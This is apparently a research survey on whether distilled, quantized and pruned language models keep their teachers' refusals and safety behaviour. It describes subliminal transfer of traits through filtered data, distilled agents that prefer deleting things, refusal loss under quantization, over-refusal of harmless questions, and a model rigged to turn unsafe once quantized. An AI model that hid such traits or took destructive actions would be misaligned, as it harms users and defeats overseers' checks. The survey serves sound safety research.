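Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, matched a hidden layer so that they could train students deeper and thinner than their teachers. If u(x) is the teacher's state at a chosen layer and v(x) is the student's, the loss is

L_hidden = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²,

where r is a learned map from the student's state to the teacher's. This is a local reconstruction objective. Romero and colleagues used it to train the student's lower half, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a student with 2.5 million weights scored 91.6%, while its teacher scored 90.2% with 9 million.

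Output matching is the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made popular with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Its usual loss is

L_output = H(y, p_S) + λ H(p_T^τ, p_S^τ).

Here H is cross-entropy, y is the correct label, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and λ sets the balance. The superscript τ means each model divides its scores by a temperature τ above 1 before applying the softmax. This raises the small probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher ranks close to the right one.

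The third target is the text that the teacher writes. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the student minimizes

L_text = −Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

When a student is trained on answers sampled from a teacher, its cross-entropy loss, averaged over many samples, equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a constant. In practice, the student sees only one or a few answers per prompt, and developers often keep only the correct ones. The method is still popular because it needs no access to the teacher's probabilities and works when the two models split text into different tokens.

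### What the learned map can hide

Students usually have narrower layers than their teachers, so their states can't be subtracted until the map r converts one width to the other. Engineers remove r after training, as *Improved Feature Distillation via Projector Ensemble* (2022) describes, so the student's later layers never receive the converted state that the loss measured.

The hidden-layer loss can therefore be small despite two problems. First, the map can omit directions in which the teacher's states are small. A linear map from a student with d coordinates can reach at most d dimensions of the teacher's space, and the squared error is lowest when these are the directions in which the teacher's states are largest. Suppose the teacher has three uncorrelated coordinates with average squares of 9, 1 and 0.01, and the third determines whether it refuses. A student with two coordinates minimizes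 the error by dropping the third, which adds an error of only 0.1% of the summed average squares.

The second problem is that the map can amplify a very weak signal in the student. If the teacher's refusal coordinate is 1 on a harmful request and the student's is 0.01, a map that multiplies by 100 brings the loss to zero. The student's later layers still receive 0.01 and may not use it.

Some evidence also suggests that hidden-layer matching helps for reasons other than copying a particular computation. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested six tasks and three architectures and found that matching usually helps, but which student layer is paired with which teacher layer hardly matters. *DistillLens* (2026) matches hidden layers through the logit lens, which uses the unembedding to turn a hidden state into token probabilities, so the student matches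 those probabilities instead of the raw hidden states. Here too, every choice of layers improved on output matching alone.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights. A small student network for classifying handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training data. A larger one, a ResNet-56 for classifying photographs into 100 classes, agreed with its teacher far less often, even with generated images added to its training data.

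Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps between student and teacher with another architecture, a larger image collection and a text classifier. Two explanations remained. The training data might not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or the optimizer might fail to find the faithful one. They concluded that optimization was a key cause and that the choice of data also affected how closely the student matched the teacher.

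When the teacher was a single network, training the student on more data raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy, because the student trained on less data had outperformed the teacher. Later papers disagree on how the two are related. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement never reached 100% but was higher when the student improved more, especially on small datasets. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and performance. A student's benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that it behaves like its teacher.

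The starting point makes a large difference. Xin and colleagues trained 4-bit copies to minimize KL divergence, starting from the teacher's own rounded weights, and the final divergence was only 0.004.

Raw agreement can also mislead. Stanton and colleagues point out that two unrelated classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. By the same arithmetic, two models that each refuse 95% of harmful requests agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither learned from the other.

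### Safety behavior lost in reasoning models

Developers now use distillation to turn ordinary models into reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four distilled students with instruction-tuned models of the same families. The students have 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and DeepSeek had trained them on the written reasoning of its R1 model.

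| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity, ordinary prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity, model told to avoid it | 13.46% | 13.77% |
| Refusals to judge simple moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Private data leaked, after examples of protecting it | 22.36% | 5.12% |
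| Private data leaked, after examples of leaking it | 96.53% | 49.70% |

In the distilled models, stereotyping on ordinary prompts more than doubled, toxicity stayed close to the baseline, and privacy improved. The models refused harmful requests far less often, and the share they handled safely fell from about 80% to 20% on one set of such requests. They also refused harmless moral questions far more often. Averaging all of these measures would hide most of the change.

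Kini and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so the students may have either failed to copy its safety behavior or copied its faults. Some of the differences in the table may also come from the choice of baseline. Kini and colleagues measured the 1.5-billion-weight student's divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, while Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the same student with a math model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct.

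KL divergence was a poor indicator of which behavior had changed. For the smallest student, it was 357 nats on the toxicity prompts and 27 on the moral questions, yet the distilled models changed much more on the moral questions. Response length probably explains much of this, because these figures sum the divergence over the whole response. The toxicity prompts call for about 150 words, and the moral questions for a one- or two-word verdict.

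Hu and colleagues also found that R1's students wrote about as much reasoning as R1 did overall, but not on the same problems. Across problems, the length of a student's reasoning had an average correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for instruction-tuned models without this distillation. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that imitating R1's text taught the students when to think longer.

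### Traits that arrive through unrelated data

A student can also acquire behavior that doesn't appear in its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student began as the same model.

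Their theorem explains why the starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with weights θ₀ and the teacher then moves a small distance δ. Let J contain the derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and one gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

Δ = η JᵀJδ,

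where η is the step size. The overlap with the teacher's own change is

δᵀΔ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same, to first order.

The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights so that both have the same J. A student with different starting weights also differs from the teacher in many unrelated ways, so matching the teacher's outputs does not necessarily move it along δ. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the first update near the shared start, not a whole training run. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the overlap weakens when the number of outputs available to the student is small relative to the width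 of the last hidden layer.

A network with two weights, a = 2 and b = 0.4, shows how this could affect refusals. Its output on ordinary text is a + b, and it refuses a harmful request if b is positive. Lowering the teacher's b by 1 makes it stop refusing and reduces its output on ordinary text from 2.4 to 1.4. A student with the original weights is then trained to match the teacher on ordinary text alone. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.5. The student then matches the teacher exactly on ordinary text, but its b is −0.1, so it also stops refusing.

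A student with a = 1 and b = 0.4 would match the teacher just as well and would still refuse. Both students have zero loss, so only the starting weights and the optimizer determine which one training produces.

### Equal loss, different behavior

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) demonstrates this with a small digit classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started with the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, although it had never trained on a digit and guessing would score 10%.

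The gradient for matching the teacher was almost perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive at 78% of the training steps, so the small overlap accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part at each step, accuracy on digits fell by 45 percentage points to 10%. The distillation loss still followed nearly the same curve, and the students matched their teachers on the training data about as well as before.

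Local matching has the same problem, because many different networks can reach the same hidden-layer loss or layer-output error on the calibration text.

### How fragile the effect is in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced subliminal learning to a single direction in the residual stream. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 30 students moved 26% of the way along their teachers' directions.

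The direction also affects the numbers the teacher writes, but in ways specific to that model, so a different model seldom picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to each matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a love of wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. This rose to 50.4% with rank 32 but only to 10.3% with rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Removing the system prompt used in training lowered the rank-32 rate to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw the trait transfer only with low-rank training.

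Kitkana and Arora trained every weight of their digit classifier, so some networks can pick up a trait without LoRA. For language models, though, number sequences look like an unreliable way to pass on a trait. More realistic training text gives stronger reason for concern.

### Harmless answers from a teacher that no longer refuses

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested refusals directly. They weakened two teachers by pushing their activations against the refusal direction, then collected the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. Each student was the original model, which they trained on these answers with LoRA. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. They defined

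transfer ratio = (rise in the student's compliance) / (rise in the teacher's compliance),

where compliance is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The student's rise is measured from the control student, and the teacher's from the unweakened teacher.

| Strength of push | Llama 2 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Transfer ratio, Llama | Transfer ratio, Qwen |
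|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama students kept refusing until their teacher had almost stopped, while the Qwen students refused steadily less often. In both families, a developer who inspected only the prompts would have found nothing harmful.

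The exact ratios are uncertain because each rate comes from only 100 requests, scored by a single AI judge. At the strongest push, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. König and colleagues did not test a random direction of the same strength, so some of the loss could come from training on a disturbed model's text rather than from the refusal direction itself. They also kept teacher and student in the same model family, as the theorem requires.

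### Dispositions that cross model families

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that safety behavior transferred between different model families. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained smaller students only on correct answers to questions that all versions of the teacher could solve.

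They tested the students with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the risk. The table also shows results when the loss left out divergence tokens, the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have produced different next tokens.

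| Student | Tokens left out | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Divergence tokens therefore account for only part of the effect. The gap also remained when other models rewrote the teachers' answers, whereas shuffling the number sequences destroyed the signal. This is probably because an explanation keeps much of its meaning when paraphrased. The shared-start theorem does not apply here, since these students began as different models from their teacher.

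Transfer was weaker with Mistral-Small as the teacher, and its Granite students barely differed. With either teacher, the students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. But the two Qwen3 teachers complied at nearly the same rate, 5.5% and 5.0% on one test, so there was little difference to pass on.

Later safety training did not remove the gap. Tang and Yen trained Granite students to prefer safe replies, which cut harmful compliance on that test to 0.5%. But a student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 65.5% of the ManagerBench scenarios, compared with 72.5% for a student of the unaltered teacher, a difference that a refusal test alone would not have shown.

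### Agents that learn to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer deleting things, then had it plan safe tasks such as reading files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word from a list that included "remove" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining plans.

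On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, did so 6.9% of the time. When the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control.

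The three training runs behind the 35.5% average varied widely, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. With a Qwen student, the average was 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, and one of the three runs fell below the baseline. On TerminalBench, a more realistic test, a student with a different bias showed it first on only 2 of 26 tasks, too few to rule out chance. Students also did not pick up a teacher's behavior of deleting only after a trigger phrase. Dang and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about how transfer weakens in settings with more possible actions.

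The experiments did not show what carries the preference. A second model checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and removed one, which did not reduce the transfer. The remaining plans contained milder actions than the control teacher's plans, so copying them should have made the student more cautious. The filter itself might carry information, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the plans and changed which tasks remained. Students still followed explicit instructions in most cases, and they nearly always obeyed when a task forbade deletion.

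### The missing test of hidden-layer matching

No published work appears to test whether matching a teacher's hidden layers preserves its refusals. The closest experiments train the student on the teacher's outputs. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trains a teacher to separate harmful from harmless prompts along its refusal direction, but the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities.

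*SafeSteer* (2026) pushes a teacher toward refusal and distills its outputs into students. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but none of the students, built on four different models, refused too often. So a teacher's behavior doesn't always transfer, even when it is extreme.

Hidden-layer matching could protect refusals better than output matching, because the student has to reproduce thousands of numbers at every token. It could also do worse, because the learned map can drop a small direction and the loss doesn't train the layers after the matched one. Those layers have to learn from another target how to turn the hidden state into a refusal.

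An experimenter could test this by training two students with the same hidden-layer loss, one on ordinary text and one on text that includes harmful requests, then giving both students and the teacher the same new harmful requests. A third student, trained on the teacher's outputs for the same text, would show whether the hidden-layer target itself makes a difference.

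## Do compressed models that keep their quality keep their refusals?

Many compressed models that keep their quality also keep their refusals, but good quality scores don't identify which ones. Some quantized models have kept their scores while refusing harmful requests much less often, and others have started to refuse more. A compressed model inherits the original's refusals, so they change only if the compression error disturbs them.

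### Nine builds with good scores and fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. Most of the quantized versions use GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. The GGUF names, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, give the approximate number of bits per weight. Another 11 are 4-bit versions made with GPTQ or AWQ. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that those multiplying large inputs lose less precision.

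Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a check of only quality, even though they refused less often. Nine builds qualified, meaning their quality score fell by at most 2 points while their refusal rate fell by at least 10. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how similar a model's text is to a reference answer.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
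|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF builds degraded less. At Q4_K_M and above, no build's refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, changed by more than 3 points.

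### Does a higher score count as unchanged quality?

Kadadekar's rule sets a minimum quality score but no maximum. That suits a developer who approves any build whose score hasn't dropped. But a build whose similarity score rises by 8 points gives noticeably different answers from the original, so it isn't an example of a faithful copy losing its refusals.

If the score can change by no more than 2 points in either direction, five of the nine builds remain. This limit excludes the three builds with the largest drops in refusal. The remaining drops range from 12 to 23 points, compared with 12 to 68 across all nine, which is still serious for models whose scores have barely changed.

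Some of these figures also depend on how Kadadekar counted refusals. The largest change in any Q3_K_S build is 8 points by the AI judge's labels, not the 14 in the table. A second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers, and all nine builds stayed in the category, but no human checked the labels. Software differences may also affect the figures, because each model has a single baseline, while the GGUF builds ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others.

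Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across the builds of each model. Each of the 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Unrelated measures would give nearly the same result, since the signs for six models would all agree by chance only about once in 32 tries. But with about eight builds per model, a modest real relation could easily produce the same pattern.

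### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested fewer models but controlled the comparison more tightly. The original and 4-bit builds of each model answered the same prompts, and Kaya specified the main tests before collecting their data. The relevant result is the paired shift, which is the change in the share of prompts the model complies with from the original to the 4-bit build.

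In one test, Kaya gave the model 562 harmful requests, started each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant one, and let the model continue. Those tokens came from a copy of the model without its refusal direction. In the other test, Kaya gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts and let it begin its own replies.

With a forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own blind labels gave a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33 points. Much of the disagreement concerned replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. The evidence that compliance rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it rose.

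Llama-3.2-3B showed no change with a forced start, but its compliance on the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests that imitate the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. It seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a jailbreak rather than better at recognizing harm, although Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance.

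Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either main test, but its refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

Lost capability does not explain these shifts. Kaya measured how much each build lowered the likelihood of the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Llama's likelihood fell the least of the three models, by 0.038 nats per token, yet Llama had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, lowered the likelihood more than any other working format in every model, but it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance after a forced start.

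### Fake rounding errors of the same size

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might make Qwen comply more and Llama comply less. To test this, Kaya created matched perturbations, which change the weights by as much as rounding does but in a different pattern.

Let W be an original weight matrix and E its rounding error, so that the 4-bit build uses W + E. Kaya made these variants of each model at full precision:

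- **Mirrored error:** W − E, which moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction.
- **Shuffled error:** the values of E in a new order within each group of 64 weights.
- **Random noise:** bell-curve noise scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same distance as under rounding.
- **Scaled error:** W + ½E and W + 2E.

Kaya also added E itself to the full-precision weights. This reproduced both shifts, so they come from the changed weights, not from the low-precision arithmetic.

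The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points and the loss of likelihood in nats per token. The Qwen results use the forced start, and the Llama results use the jailbreak prompts.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B compliance | Qwen2.5-3B likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B compliance | Llama-3.2-3B likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
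| Mirrored error | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155 to 0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138 to 0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The six shuffled and random versions of the error changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. The mirrored error shifted each model's compliance in the opposite direction from the real error. Neither mirrored result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real error's result. Scaling the real error up or down changed compliance nearly in proportion. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error and not only on its size.

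This does not show that rounding is uniquely dangerous. Individual random errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, although their average effect was near zero. Almost any error of this size may shift compliance in one direction or the other, including rounding error. In both models, rounding shifted compliance more than any of the six random errors did, but six is a small sample. Even if rounding error acted like another random error, it would have a one in seven chance of causing the largest shift in a given model.

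The case is weaker for Llama than for Qwen, because Llama may have some general tendency to comply less when its weights are disturbed. Its three shuffled errors lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift. MXFP4, whose rounding error is almost perpendicular to that of the default 4-bit format, lowered it by 16.0 points. The real error changed compliance by −10.3 points and the mirrored error by +3.7. Their average, −3.3 points, estimates the part of the shift that stays the same when the error is mirrored, which is about a third of the total.

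### Why refusals can change before likelihood does

The most worrying result came from the half-size error in Llama, where compliance fell by 5.8 points but likelihood fell by only 0.005 nats per token. Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss a drop in likelihood that small.

The Taylor expansion behind optimal brain damage suggests why the two measures separate. If a is the scale of the error, then for small errors

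change in compliance ≈ s × a

loss of likelihood ≈ c × a²,

where s and c are constants for that model and that pattern of error. The first-order term nearly drops out of the likelihood because the original model is already close to the best predictor of its own replies. Nothing in training puts the rate of compliance at a maximum or minimum, so its first-order term remains. Halving the error should then halve the change in compliance but cut the loss of likelihood to a quarter.

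Kaya's measurements roughly fit this. At half the error, Llama showed 56% of its full shift and 13% of its full likelihood loss, while Qwen showed 44% and 23%. Qwen's shift at half the error is not significant on its own.

This is a clear counterexample to the first view. Halving the rounding error brings every weight matrix closer to the original than the real 4-bit build does, and ordinary likelihood hardly changes, yet refusals still shift. The view holds up better when the error is much smaller. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests.

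The second view has some support, because errors of equal size had opposite effects. But the half-size error in Llama would probably have little effect on a KL target unless the text included prompts the model might refuse.

Kaya's results favor testing each finished build directly, as proposed in the third view. Random errors had almost no effect on average, and quantization made Llama refuse more, so the results don't support the idea that any disturbance reduces refusals. However, Liu and colleagues saw more harmful replies after adding noise to a larger Llama model, so the average effect may differ between models.

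### Pruning can replace refusals with nonsense

Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, the vision-language model in which they found refusal widely distributed. They used Wanda, a local method that deletes the weights with the smallest product of their own size and the size of their input. This approximately minimizes the error in each layer's output. An AI judge sorted the replies to 420 harmful inputs into coherent refusals, incoherent text and harmful compliance.

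The original model refused 39.0% of the inputs. With 30% of the weights deleted, it refused 31.7%, and 3.8% of its replies were incoherent. With 50% deleted, refusals fell to 22.0% and incoherent replies rose to 22.0%. Harmful compliance fell from 64.4% to 56.1% between these two levels because more of the replies were incoherent.

A test that counts every reply without harmful content as safe would have scored the half-pruned model at 44.0%, better than the original. A user would soon notice this model was broken. The smaller loss at 30% pruning is easier to miss because nearly all the text is still coherent. Quantizing the model to 4 bits had a milder effect: 33.9% of replies were refusals and 1.9% were incoherent.

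### The same model in different builds

Audits of quantized models have produced very different results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) concludes that quantization consistently degrades safety. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites another audit that found ordinary 4-bit quantization close to neutral for most models.

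One reason is that the audits test different builds. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B, with different results. Kadadekar found that the AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 21 to 23 points less often. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ build showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The prompts and quantization software also differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both studies found little net change in refusal with Q4_K_M.

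Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that the safest quantization method depends on the model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,067 difficult safety questions. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge rated safe.

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
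| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits did not reliably predict safety either, since Llama was safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4. These results fit Kaya's explanation that each build has its own rounding error, which can make refusals more or less frequent. An attacker can also exploit rounding by preparing a model that behaves safely until someone quantizes it.

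### What an audit counts

Some audits count only lost refusals. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models 100 harmful prompts each and conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards. They report how many refusals each model lost and how many labels changed in total. Subtracting one from the other gives the refusals that each model gained:

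| Model | Lost, 4 bits | Gained, 4 bits | Lost, 20% pruned | Gained, 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

At 4 bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. After pruning, they lost 44 and gained 40. Many individual answers changed, but the overall refusal rate stayed about the same. The lost refusals are still real failures if the labels are right.

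Churn is common because small errors easily reverse close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score or compare replies, describes the chance of a reversal as

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where m is the original model's margin, σ is the typical size of the quantization noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin three times as large gives about 0.1%. In one test, 4-bit rounding reversed 6.4% of a model's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.07 points. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar concentration of flips. In one 4-bit build, 86% of them fell among the 16% of questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7.

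The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Without a forced start, Kaya's original Qwen3-4B complied with only 0.4% of the plain harmful requests, and its 4-bit build with 0.5%. An audit limited to such requests would find almost no difference, because the model refuses them by a wide margin. *QuantiBias* (2026) gives the same explanation for why some models kept their refusals at lower precision while stereotypes in their open-ended writing increased.

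The method of detecting refusals can also create a false effect. Abbas and colleagues describe the measured refusal rate as

measured rate = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Here π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and c is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as non-refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If quantization changes the wording so that the detector recognizes 70% of refusals instead of 80%, the measured rate falls from 48% to 42%, even though the model refuses just as often.

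Keyword detectors can miss refusals. Abbas and colleagues had people label a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, and one common detector found only a third of the refusals in it. It missed some because the model wrote curly apostrophes and the detector matched only straight ones.

In eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, a corrected detector measured an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After adjusting for the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimate that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The adjustment assumes that the detectors' errors are the same before and after quantization, which the study's small sample could not confirm. The changes also varied widely between models. The corrected detector measured a net drop in refusals of 18.5 points in one model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in one model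 and fell by 15.2 in another.

Multiple-choice safety tests can miss the loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench both with and without its refusal direction, but removing that direction raised the share of unsafe answers from 7.4% to 37.0% in their human evaluation of written replies. SafetyBench scores may depend more on general ability than on refusal. Wee and colleagues tested six earlier quantization methods on the same model. Among the four that transform the weights before rounding, lower perplexity always went with a higher SafetyBench score. The other two had by far the highest perplexities and the lowest scores.

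Most of this evidence comes from small models and automated judges. Kaya was the only human annotator in that study, and Kharinaev and colleagues' human evaluation covered only four versions of one model. Most audits test only one build of a given model in each format, so they can't show how much refusal varies with the calibration text or the grouping of the weights.

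## Which checks on the whole model catch the failures?

Quick checks catch a model that has broken down, but they often miss a change in which requests it refuses. The most dependable way to find such a change is to give the original and altered models the same requests, including some they might refuse, and compare the replies. This is also the slowest check, so engineers usually start with a quicker one.

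### Perplexity

Measuring perplexity takes one run of the altered model over a sample of text, and it catches severe damage because a disabling edit can multiply perplexity by several hundred. On the original model's replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, which was enough on its own to reject that copy, while an AWQ copy lost 0.08.

A model's predictions can change in ways that cancel out in its perplexity. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 at two positions, and the altered model gives it 0.25 at one and 1.0 at the other. Both models have a perplexity of 2. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in four quantized copies of a real model. Their log-probabilities on Wikipedia text looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Increasing such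 noise makes the model's writing worse but leaves its perplexity unchanged.

### KL divergence

Measuring KL divergence requires running both models on the same text. It can't be negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel each other out.

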